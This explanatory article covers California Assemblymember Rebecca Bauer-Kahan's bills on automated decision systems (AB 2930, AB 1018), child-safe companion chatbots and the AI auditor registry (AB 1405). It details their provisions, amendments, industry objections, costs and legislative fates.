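# Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's California bills on automated decisions and child-safe chatbots

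## Who is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, and what does she argue about AI?

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (born 1978) is an American attorney and Democratic politician who sits in the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, for a suburban district east of San Francisco Bay. She has held the seat since December 2018 and chairs the Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which hears many of the chamber's bills on artificial intelligence. She wrote two bills on software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, AB 2930 (2024) and AB 1018 (2025–26), and one on chatbots that keep children company, AB 1064 (2025). None of the three became law. A later chatbot law that she co-wrote, SB 1119, won the governor's signature in September 2026, a day after a law of hers that sets up a public registry of AI auditors. ("AB" marks a bill that began in the Assembly, "SB" one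 that began in the Senate.)

### Career and committee

Bauer-Kahan studied psychology at the University of Pennsylvania and law at Georgetown. As a lawyer she specialized in environmental law, led internal investigations at corporations and worked on intellectual property cases with technology companies. She also taught appellate law and legal research at Santa Clara and Golden Gate universities, according to *Rebecca Bauer-Kahan*, a profile by the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters. In 2018 she unseated the Republican incumbent, Catharine Baker, by about 4,500 votes, and in the next three elections she won between 64% and 67% of the vote. Much of her legislation is unrelated to technology. She founded the Assembly's Select Committee on Reproductive Health and has written laws on abortion privacy, insurance and a mental health crisis line. She has voted with the Democratic majority 99.4% of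 the time, according to *Rebecca Bauer-Kahan*, an entry in the California Target Book political database.

A committee chair has more influence over a bill than her one vote out of fifteen. She controls the hearing calendar, and the committee's staff write the analysis that members read before they vote. Staff often propose amendments with the analysis, and an author who wants a favorable recommendation usually accepts them. The committee also hears Senate bills on AI after they pass the Senate. One example is Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which in its July 2026 form would have created a seven-member commission on AI standards. Encode, an AI advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the members. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the staff analysis for the hearing, records that McNerney agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly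 and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each.

Her own bills also go through the committee she chairs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), the analysis of her bill on AI auditors, lists her at the top as both the committee's chair and the bill's author. Praise from the committee's staff is therefore weak evidence of her bills' merits. But the chair's power over a bill ends when it leaves the committee, and her three best-known AI bills all failed after that point.

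### The terms of the debate

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a person into a score, classification or recommendation, which someone then uses to assist or replace human judgment. For example, a tenant-screening program might read an applicant's credit and rental history and return a score, and a landlord who pays for the service might turn away everyone below a cutoff. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a collection of that bill's texts, votes and analyses, reproduces a similar definition that was already in California law. That definition covers only systems that materially affect people, so it excludes a program that ranks spare parts in a warehouse. A consequential decision is one about access to, or the terms for, something like work, housing, credit, health care or education.

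The company that designed, built or substantially modified the screening program is its developer, and the landlord who uses it to help make a decision about someone is its deployer. They have different duties because the developer may know how the program works but not which applicants it will be used on, while the deployer knows the applicants but may not know how the program calculates its score.

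Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system produces unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for people who share a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability, whether or not anyone intends it. A much-cited American case is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risks than white defendants, even after controlling for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the margin as 77%. The program's maker disputed the analysis, and researchers have argued ever since about which measure of fairness such a program should satisfy. People can therefore disagree about whether a disparity is "unjustified" under the definition.

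A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user. For example, a fifteen-year-old might tell the same app character about her day every evening, and it might ask about yesterday's quarrel with a friend. A bank's customer-service chatbot that explains a card fee is not a companion chatbot, though the exact definition differs from bill to bill. The operator is the person or company that makes the chatbot available to users in California.

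### How a California bill becomes law, or doesn't

A bill starts in its author's house, where one or more policy committees consider its merits and then an appropriations committee considers its cost. The appropriations committee can place an expensive bill on its suspense file, and it later releases some of the bills on that list and holds the rest. Bills that get through go to the floor, where most need a majority of the full membership, which is 41 of 80 in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. The second house then repeats the process, and if it amends the bill, the first house must agree to the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives September 30 as his deadline for the final bills of 2026. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in both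 houses, but it has not done so in decades.

Legislative sessions last two years, so a bill that stalls in the first year can be held over to the second, and is then called a two-year bill. An author who lacks the votes on the floor can have the bill moved to the inactive file, a list of bills that will not come to a vote for now. If a bill has not passed when the session ends, its author has to reintroduce it under a new number to try again.

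Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, the auditor bill, in February 2025. It passed her own committee 11–1 and the Assembly Appropriations Committee 11–0, and two Senate policy committees approved it 11–1 and 11–2. Cost then became an obstacle. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported a cost of $5 million to $10 million a year; in April the Government Operations Agency, which would run the program, had given the same range for the initial costs alone. The committee held the bill in late August, and it was still on the suspense file the following July. Webster (2026), in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills*, reported on June 18 that Bauer-Kahan and McNerney had joined forces on AB 1405 and SB 813. Under its July text, SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 did. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026.

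In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group or official who proposes or backs it and campaigns for it, while its author is the legislator who carries it. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. AB 1405 had no outside sponsor at the start. The committee's staff called it "author-sponsored", so it is a fair guide to what Bauer-Kahan herself wants.

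### Her argument for outside scrutiny

Bauer-Kahan argues for AB 1405 by comparing AI audits to financial audits. "Just as financial audits improve transparency and mitigate risks in capital markets," she argued in the author's statement, which CalMatters reproduces, independent third-party audits have a critical role in the responsible development and use of AI. She says a well-designed audit can identify risks, check a system against ethical and legal standards, and give the public grounds for trust. The comparison implies that a company's assurances about its own product are not enough, just as investors would not accept accounts that nobody outside the firm had examined.

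The staff of her committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also argue that the public cannot do the checking itself. Anyone can verify that a calculator adds two numbers correctly, they point out, but a program that weighs essays, grades and extracurricular activities for a college is nearly impossible to assess from its output, and its design is usually a trade secret. Their oldest example, which predates modern AI, is a booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program put American's flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told congressional investigators that this preferential display was the competitive reason for having built the system.

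The weak point in the comparison is that accounting has settled standards and AI auditing has very few. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups made this point in a letter against AB 1405 that called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They argued that coming from outside matters less for an auditor than belonging to a profession with certification, duties of confidentiality and penalties for misconduct. The committee's staff took the letter to mean that industry objects to the absence of a framework, not to auditing itself. That reading is convenient for the chair's bill, since the groups were opposing an attempt to build such a framework. Still, the groups' description of the field is hard to dispute. In 2025, the Assembly's own appropriations staff found no consensus on how to conduct an AI audit or what professional standards should apply.

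Her bills repeatedly call for outside checks. AB 1018 and one version of AB 1064 would have required developers to hire independent auditors. The duties that her bills on automated decisions would have imposed also reflect two other ideas. The first is that people should know when a machine helps decide about them, because an applicant who never learns that she was denied an apartment over a score cannot correct the data behind it. The second is that civil rights protections that already bind human decision makers should also apply to software. A landlord who may not reject tenants for their race should not be free to use a program that has that effect.

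### The auditor registry and its companion law

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Both new laws define the term as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

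Registered auditors pay an annual fee and supply information for the agency to publish. They must give the audited company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. They may not seek or accept a job with that company while they are working on the audit. They also may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules and are overseen by their own board.

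The bill changed after its 2025 text, which set a start date of 2027. That text also barred auditors from working for a company within twelve months of auditing it, or auditing one that had employed them in the previous twelve months. The official digest of the final text lists no such fixed periods, only the ban on job talks during the audit and the general test for conflicts of interest, which leaves more to the agency's judgment.

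SB 813 deals with a more select group, independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems and models. The signed law omits the commission that was in the July draft. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary framework under the Government Operations Agency that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets requirements for the organizations' expertise, methods and independence. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires every AI company to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". AB 1405 governs who may perform an audit when another statute requires one. One such statute, SB 1119, followed the next day and requires independent child safety audits of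 companion chatbots, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*.

OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, sent only a letter of concern about AB 1405 in 2025, arguing that auditing was new and expensive. By 2026, Xinhua reported, it opposed both bills because it feared California would create separate rules while national and international standards were still being developed.

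### Catastrophic risk

In her statement for AB 1405, Bauer-Kahan mentions risks in general but not catastrophic ones or frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Her bills on automated decisions, chatbots, deepfakes and children's data concern products already in use and the people they may harm. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the state's frontier safety law, SB 53 of 2025. McNerney was much blunter than Bauer-Kahan had been in her AB 1405 statement. When Newsom signed SB 813, he said that the most powerful systems, teamed with AI agents, "pose real threats to humanity". The July 2026 analysis by her committee's staff, which is not a statement of her own views, does discuss catastrophic risks. It quotes at length from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants mandatory outside tests of powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated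 AI research.

The registry could still help with oversight of frontier AI. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would make independent oversight of advanced AI mandatory and authorize emergency shutdowns of dangerous models. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to move quickly with the legislature on independent verification. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes in the same collection that the recommendations do not settle who selects and pays the verifiers. Accounting is not a reassuring precedent, since companies generally pay for their own audits.

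### Other measures

Two more of her bills became law on October 13, 2025, the day Newsom vetoed AB 1064. AB 56, sponsored by Attorney General Rob Bonta, requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings. It concerns social media more than AI, but shares the chatbot bills' concern with children. AB 621 deals with deepfake pornography. Victims, including minors, can now seek up to $250,000 per action from third parties who knowingly help distribute sexually explicit material without consent, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025).

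An earlier attempt, AB 2877 of 2024, would have stopped businesses from training AI on the personal data of children aged 16 and under without a parent's authorization. Her own committee passed it 11–0, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Authors Bill to Protect Children's Data from AI*, but it did not become law.

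## What would AB 2930 have required, and why was it shelved?

AB 2930, introduced in February 2024, was Bauer-Kahan's second attempt to regulate automated decisions. Her first, AB 331 of 2023, passed two Assembly policy committees before the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on the suspense file. AB 2930 drew on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published in October 2022. It kept AB 331's core requirement that developers and deployers write impact assessments that checked their systems for discrimination.

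AB 2930 had weaker enforcement provisions than the earlier bill, AB 331. That bill would have let individuals sue a deployer, while AB 2930 left lawsuits to public officials, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision tools* (2024), the staff analysis for the first hearing. AB 331 would also have made companies send every assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department within 60 days of completing it, but under AB 2930 they would have had to hand one over only if the state asked.

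### Which decisions it covered

The last broad version of the bill was the July 3, 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2930* (2024). It applied to AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one, meaning an element that could change the outcome. Consequential decisions covered government benefits and penalties, as well as thirteen other areas, including employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, financial services, criminal justice and voting. Several of these areas were broad. Education, for example, covered admissions, discipline, financial aid and software that detects cheating.

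### One applicant's path through the bill

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a retail chain with 400 employees, which screens applicants with a résumé-scoring program that it bought from a software company. The software company is the developer. Before offering the program to employers, it would have had to complete an impact assessment covering these points:

- the program's purpose, its outputs and how employers would use them
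- the categories of personal information it processes
- the risk of algorithmic discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics, and the steps taken to reduce that risk
- how the company had evaluated the program's validity, reliability and relevance

The developer would have had to repeat the assessment every year, and as soon as feasible after any substantial modification. A program on the market before 2025 would have needed its first assessment before January 1, 2026. The developer would also have had to give the chain the results, along with the program's known limitations and the type of data used to train it. It could have withheld trade secrets if it told the chain that it was doing so and on what basis.

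The chain, as deployer, would have had to do its own assessment before first using the program and every year after that. It could have skipped the initial assessment if it used the program as intended, made no substantial modifications and had the developer's assessment and documentation. This was a significant concession, because a vendor cannot know who will apply to a particular employer. Deployers with fewer than 55 employees would have been exempt unless their system had affected more than 999 people in the previous year.

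If the developer's assessment found a reasonable risk of algorithmic discrimination, the developer could not have offered the program until it had mitigated the risk. The same finding in the chain's assessment would have stopped the chain from using it. The April version had banned the use of systems that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. Under the July text, a company whose assessment overlooked a problem would not have broken this rule, although existing civil rights law would still have applied.

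Before using the program to score the applicant, the chain would have had to tell her about it. The notice would have had to explain in plain language which characteristics the program measured, how it measured them and how the result affected the decision. It would also have had to summarize the latest impact assessment.

She could have asked for a different selection process only if one was technically feasible and the decision rested solely on the program's output. For example, she could have asked if the chain automatically rejected everyone who scored below 60, but not if a recruiter looked at each score before rejecting anyone. After the decision, the chain would have had to explain to her in simple terms the main factors behind it and the program's role, and let her correct wrong data. If the program had missed two years of her work history, she could have corrected the record, but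 the bill gave her no right to have the chain reconsider her application.

### Who could enforce it

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, could have requested any impact assessment, and the company would have had 30 days to supply it. A company that failed to do so could have been fined up to $10,000 for each day it used the system without submitting the assessment.

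AB 2930 would have let the Attorney General, the Civil Rights Department, and district, county and city attorneys sue over any violation. A court could have ordered the company to comply and pay legal costs, but it could have awarded the civil penalty of $25,000 per violation only in cases involving algorithmic discrimination. Officials would have had to give 45 days' notice before suing for an injunction, and a company could have avoided the injunction by fixing the violation in that time and swearing that it had done so.

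### The evidence of biased systems

Bauer-Kahan argued that unrepresentative data, faulty classifications and flawed design can make automated systems discriminatory, and that they "can exacerbate the harms they are intended to address". The Assembly committee's staff supplied most of the examples. They also acknowledged that the systems are often beneficial, citing a breast cancer screening program that raised the detection rate at a Hungarian clinic by 13%.

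The largest numbers come from an investigation of 2019 mortgage applications by the news organization The Markup. Lenders were 40% more likely to turn down Latino applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 70% for Native American applicants and 80% for Black applicants. These figures describe lenders' final decisions, so they do not by themselves separate the effect of software from that of loan officers.

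The committee's staff cited a tool developed in 2007 to estimate whether someone who had previously had a cesarean section could safely give birth vaginally. A 2017 study found that it predicted lower chances of success for Black and Latino patients than for non-Hispanic white women. As a result, according to the staff, doctors performed more cesareans on Black and Latino patients. The staff also cited racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending.

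The main example in hiring was Amazon. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision tools* (2024), citing a Reuters report, describes a program the company began building in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and realized by 2015 that it was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

The Amazon case supports the bill's method, because a company examined its own product and found the fault. The other cases point to a weakness in that method, because journalists and researchers uncovered those disparities from outside, and AB 2930 did not require an outside audit.

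### Objections from business and government

Business groups first complained that the bill was too broad. A coalition of trade associations said it applied to "every industry imaginable" and was not limited to high-risk uses. The Consumer Technology Association objected that companies would have to assess any covered system, whatever its risk. Supporters replied that the decisions the bill covered were high-stakes. Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates and the Greenlining Institute wrote that automated decision tools increasingly determine access to housing, employment and credit.

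Health care, finance and insurance groups each sought exemptions, arguing that other laws already regulated them. The Senate committee's staff pointed out that the bill added to existing law without replacing any of it. That addressed the concern about conflicting rights and remedies, but not the complaint about duplicate paperwork.

The dispute over liability led to a change in the bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination. Google opposed the earlier version, which covered "unjustified" differences in treatment, because it would hold software to a different standard from human decision makers. It asked for "unlawful" instead, and the bill used that word by late June. Senate committee staff attributed the change to businesses' concerns that the old wording was unclear. Google also wanted to replace "contributes to" with "results in", but the July text kept the original phrase.

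Trade associations also won amendments that exempted all impact assessments given to the state from public records requests. They had argued that companies would be less candid if the documents could become "fodder for litigation".

Microsoft said in April that the bill aligned with its own framework for responsible AI, and Workday, which sells personnel software, called it a "sensible way forward". By July, neither company was on the Senate committee's list of supporters.

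The privacy agency's staff objected that the bill overlapped with the agency's own draft rules on automated decisions, which also required risk assessments, notices and a right to opt out. In the July memo *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024), the agency's deputy director for policy, warned that two sets of requirements would confuse businesses covered by both. Mahoney recommended supporting the bill if Bauer-Kahan amended it to give the agency enforcement power and to count equivalent assessments under other laws as compliance. Bauer-Kahan had improved the bill's notice requirements in June, but she told the agency that she needed more time on the other suggestions.

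Objections to the bill's cost reshaped it. CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024) reproduces the estimates before the Senate Appropriations Committee. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, expected to spend $14.7 million in the first year and $13.3 million a year after that, because courts use automated systems in bail and sentencing decisions and to reduce fines. The privacy agency estimated about $3 million for its first year. The Civil Rights Department expected annual costs between the low millions and the low tens of millions.

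The committee's staff added that local agencies might spend tens of millions of dollars each per year, and billions in total. That estimate is doubtful. In May the Assembly's appropriations staff had put the annual cost to all local agencies combined at tens to hundreds of millions. Bauer-Kahan had tried to ease the burden on state agencies by giving them until 2031 to comply fully.

### Critics who thought it too weak

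A coalition that included TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and the service workers' union SEIU California said in April that it would support the bill only if Bauer-Kahan amended it. The bill then covered systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision, and the coalition feared that an employer could avoid it by having a person rubber-stamp the software's recommendations. Bauer-Kahan changed "controlling" to "substantial" and strengthened the notice and enforcement provisions. She did not agree to require independent auditors or to leave the management of existing workers to separate legislation, as the coalition had also asked. Because of the amendments, several groups fully supported the bill by July.

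Mahoney criticized the gap in the opt-out that would have affected the job applicant, and wanted the opt-out to cover decisions in which software played a substantial role. The privacy agency's staff also wanted narrower exemptions. The bill excluded technology for detecting fraud or illegal activity, even when it made a consequential decision. The bill might not have applied at all to a program that flagged people for fraud and cut off their unemployment benefits. Colorado's law had closed this loophole, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that Bauer-Kahan do the same, but the July 3 text left it open.

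Two civil liberties groups, ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the bill outright. The foundation argued that a single set of standards could not suit so many kinds of decision.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff made the harshest criticism, suggesting that the bill might permit discrimination that was already illegal. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which preserved all rights and remedies under other laws. But the staff were right that developers would largely have decided for themselves whether a risk was reasonable and whether they had done enough to mitigate it.

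### The August cuts and the end of the bill

The Assembly passed AB 2930 by 50 votes to 14 on May 21, 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 9–2 in July. On August 15 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved it 4–2, but only after limiting it to employment decisions about hiring, firing, pay, promotion and the automated allocation of tasks. The committee removed housing, health care, lending, education and criminal justice from the bill. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024) described the cut as an attempt to reduce costs.

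The committee also removed government agencies from the bill, eliminated the privacy agency's fines, and left the Civil Rights Department as the only enforcer. The retail chain would still have had to give the applicant notice and an explanation, but the bill would have required nothing of a landlord using similar software to evaluate a prospective tenant. Further amendments on August 28 replaced "automated decision tool" with "automated decision system" and restored the Civil Rights Department's power to request assessments.

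The Senate never voted on the final version of the bill. It went to the inactive file on August 31, about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024). The official history shows that Senator Thomas Umberg, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, requested the move, but includes no reason.

Cost only partly explains why the bill was shelved, because the August cuts had already removed the expense to courts, local governments and most state agencies. About thirty organizations were still listed as opponents on August 28, against about a dozen supporters, though many of the opponents came from industries such as banking and insurance, whose decisions about customers the bill no longer covered. The narrower bill also faced a new problem of overlap, because California's Civil Rights Council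 was already drafting rules on automated employment decisions. Zweifel-Keegan pointed this out that August in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Bauer-Kahan returned to the broader approach with AB 1018 in 2025.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Her framework had more success in Colorado, whose governor signed the first comprehensive state law on AI discrimination, SB 24-205, on May 17, 2024. Zweifel-Keegan calls AB 331 the "common ancestor" of that law, AB 2930 and a failed Connecticut bill. All three included impact assessments and safeguards against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's law also required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from such discrimination. AB 2930's rule that companies must disclose when they withhold trade secrets came, in turn, from the Colorado law.

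Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the law's provisions with narrower ones. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions neither impact assessments nor the general duty of reasonable care. Developers must instead give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must tell people when they are interacting with a covered system.

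If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and request meaningful human review. The job applicant could therefore seek reconsideration in Colorado, which AB 2930 did not offer, but the employer would have to do less in advance to check whether its software discriminated. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

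These duties begin on January 1, 2027. California's privacy agency has since completed the rules that overlapped with AB 2930, and they take effect on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). In Colorado, the details were still in dispute in late October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, urged the state to strengthen the rules.

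## What did AB 1018 change, and why did it die in 2026?

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 in February 2025, less than six months after AB 2930 died. The new bill restored the broad scope that AB 2930 had lost in its last weeks and added independent audits, which several advocacy groups had failed to get into the earlier bill. Two of those groups, the union SEIU California and TechEquity (through TechEquity Action), sponsored the new bill. Staff of her own committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the audits a "substantial but controversial provision" in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Over the next eighteen months she gave up the audits, the testing and a right to opt out, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

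### From audits to appeals

The April 2025 text would have required developers to evaluate a system's performance before releasing it and at least once a year afterward. Each evaluation would have recorded how accurate and reliable the developer expected the system to be, whether it treated protected groups differently by design, and whether it was likely to affect them differently in practice. If the developer found either kind of difference, it would have had to document whether the difference was necessary and whether it had considered alternatives.

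An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance. Deployers whose system affected 6,000 or more people in three years would have needed a separate audit of how it performed in use, with the first due before 2030. People could have opted out of the software before a decision, except in medical emergencies or when dealing with financial institutions.

The audits addressed a weakness in AB 2930, which had relied on companies to find their own faults. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) argued that mandatory audits would stop companies from competing by skimping on safety and would leave records that courts could use. Committee staff added that state agencies lack the money and expertise to do the checking themselves. But they quoted a federal report that recommended independent audits but said much of the work on standards still had to be done.

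On September 5, 2025, Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill. She kept the developer's evaluation, now called an impact assessment, but removed the opt-out and the deployers' audits. Developers would not have needed an auditor until 2030. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) says the amendments excluded generative AI, but the exclusion applied only to systems not intended or advertised for consequential decisions. The bill would still have covered a chatbot sold to landlords for ranking applicants, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that a landlord used for the same job.

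The amendments of August 21, 2026 removed the assessments and the remaining audits. They also introduced the "adverse outcome" test, which the Orange County Business Council considered the most significant change (*Automated decision systems legislation reactivated*, 2026). An adverse outcome was a decision that denied, ended or materially reduced someone's access to an opportunity or service. Materially worse terms also counted if they were likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. A landlord's demand for a deposit that an applicant could not pay might have met the test even if the landlord did not formally reject her.

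Bauer-Kahan amended the bill for the last time on August 28. The table compares the three main stages.

| | April 2025 | September 5, 2025 | August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's testing | Yearly performance evaluation | Yearly impact assessment | None |
| Independent audits | Developers and larger deployers | Developers only, from 2030 | None |
| Opt-out | Yes, with exceptions | No | No |
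| Explanation after a decision | Every decision, within 5 days | Every decision, within 5 days | Adverse outcomes only, within 30 days |
| Correction and appeal | Every decision | Every decision | Adverse outcomes only, if the deployer has more than 25 employees |
| Who could sue | Attorney General, local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner (employment only) | The same | Attorney General |

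The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1018* reproduces in part, covered seven areas: employment, education, housing, health care, financial services, insurance, and government benefits and services. It no longer covered criminal justice, elections, utilities or legal services, among other areas. Developers would have had to give deployers instructions and technical information. The bill still defined "disparate impact" but no longer required anyone to check for it.

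### A tenant turned down by a score

Suppose a property company with 40 employees rejects a woman's application for an apartment because a screening program gave her 52 points and the company's cutoff is 60. The program counted the eviction of someone else with the same name.

The September 2025 text would have required the company to send her a written disclosure before it finalized the decision. The company would have had to identify the program, its version and its developer, list the characteristics the program assessed, the sources of her data and any factors known to weigh especially heavily, and say whether a person would review the score. It would have had to send a second disclosure with much of the same information within five days after the decision. She would then have had 30 business days to correct the eviction record and appeal.

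Under the final text, which CalMatters' *AB 1018* reproduces alongside earlier versions, she would have learned less, and later. Before the decision, the company would only have had to notify her that it was using such a system and explain how to find out what kinds of information the system assessed and whom to contact. A general notice on its website would have been enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company would have had to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and tell her how to request more information. If she requested it, the company would have had 30 business days to tell her which characteristics and data sources the system had used, which factors had weighed most, and whether a person had reviewed the result.

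She could still have corrected the record and appealed. If the correction changed the result, the company would have had 30 days to reverse its decision "if feasible". A reversal might not have been feasible if another tenant had moved in. If the company rejected her appeal, it would have had to explain why. A landlord with 25 or fewer employees would have had to explain its decision to her, but would not have had to let her correct the record or appeal.

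The final text also moved the description of her rights out of the notices and into information she would have had to request. She would have had 30 business days to use those rights, but the text did not specify when that period began. If it began on the day of the rejection, it could have expired before the company had to tell her about it.

Neither version would have let her sue under the bill, although both preserved her rights under existing civil rights law. Under either version, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Until 2030, the final text would have required the Attorney General to first notify a company of any fixable violation and wait 60 days. This cure period would not have applied to companies that knowingly broke the law or to developers with an earlier violation or notice.

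### What the final text exempted

The bill exempted medical devices under federal oversight and systems used solely for cybersecurity, advertising, flying aircraft or protecting people's physical safety. A landlord would not have triggered the bill's duties by relying on an ordinary consumer credit score.

The August 28 amendments expanded AB 1018's exemption for detecting fraudulent electronic payments to cover fraud and identity theft in general. The change risked again exempting software that detects benefit fraud, a gap critics had found in AB 2930.

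The other exemption covered organizations regulated by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including hospitals and health insurers. They would still have had to give notice before a decision, and the full bill would have applied to their decisions about employment and about patients' eligibility for financial assistance. But a patient whose insurer used software to deny a treatment would have had no right under AB 1018 to an explanation or an appeal.

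Employers could also have sorted résumés by genuine job qualifications without explaining the result to rejected applicants. Those applicants would have kept the right to appeal, but employers would not have had to write to them about it.

### Objections and replies

The 2025 versions of AB 1018 advanced easily. The Assembly passed the bill 50–16 on June 2, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11–2 in July, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved it 5–2 on August 29. Supporters included labor unions, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

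The sponsors told senators that banks had used lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. They cited The Markup's investigation, but it had found a smaller gap nationally. They also cited a health care program that underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

By September more than 70 organizations opposed the bill. They included the Business Software Alliance, the California Hospital Association and lenders' groups, as well as public bodies such as the University of California, Los Angeles County and the Judicial Council.

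Their most persistent complaint was that the bill was too broad. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (August 2025) that it covered businesses of every size and even lower-risk software. A year later, the chamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) still called for limiting the bill to tools that replace humans in important decisions, excluding those that only assist them. That limit would have exempted many harmless programs, but it would also have invited the rubber-stamping of automated decisions that advocacy groups had feared under AB 2930.

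Some complaints that the bill was too broad led to changes. The State Water Board had warned that the definition of an automated decision system could include Excel workbooks, and the final text explicitly excluded spreadsheets.

Small-business owners who signed the Connected Commerce Council's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) feared that software companies would raise prices to cover the cost of compliance. Removing the assessments and audits should have eased that concern, but the chamber replied that deployers would still have to identify the systems covered, send notices, run an appeals process and train staff.

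The chamber also complained in its 2026 alert that the bill lacked a 60-day cure period, enforcement by the Attorney General alone and a limit to larger businesses. The August 28 text included the cure period and the exclusive enforcement, and it limited the correction and appeal requirements to larger businesses. It did not meet the chamber's two highest priorities, which were a narrower scope and the removal of the notices and appeals that by then made up most of what was left of the bill.

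Lenders objected that AB 1018 would duplicate notices under federal law, which already requires them to explain a denial of credit and to give applicants a way to dispute inaccurate data. They also argued that appeals would require them to evaluate mortgages by hand, which the industry had not regularly done for nearly three decades. In July 2025 Bauer-Kahan agreed to exempt financial institutions from the duties of developers. Under the final text, a lender could also use its federal notice if it contained the information that AB 1018 required. This addressed the complaint about duplicate notices, but the bill kept the right to appeal, so the objection about evaluating mortgages by hand remained.

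The Orange County Business Council made a broader version of the same argument. It called the 2026 amendments "meaningful improvements" but objected to adding more state rules to those already covering privacy, employment and consumer protection.

### The cost to the state

Some of opponents' largest cost figures came from public agencies. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million at first and about $24 million a year after that. The Senate Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that the bill could cost state agencies together hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and local agencies a similar amount.

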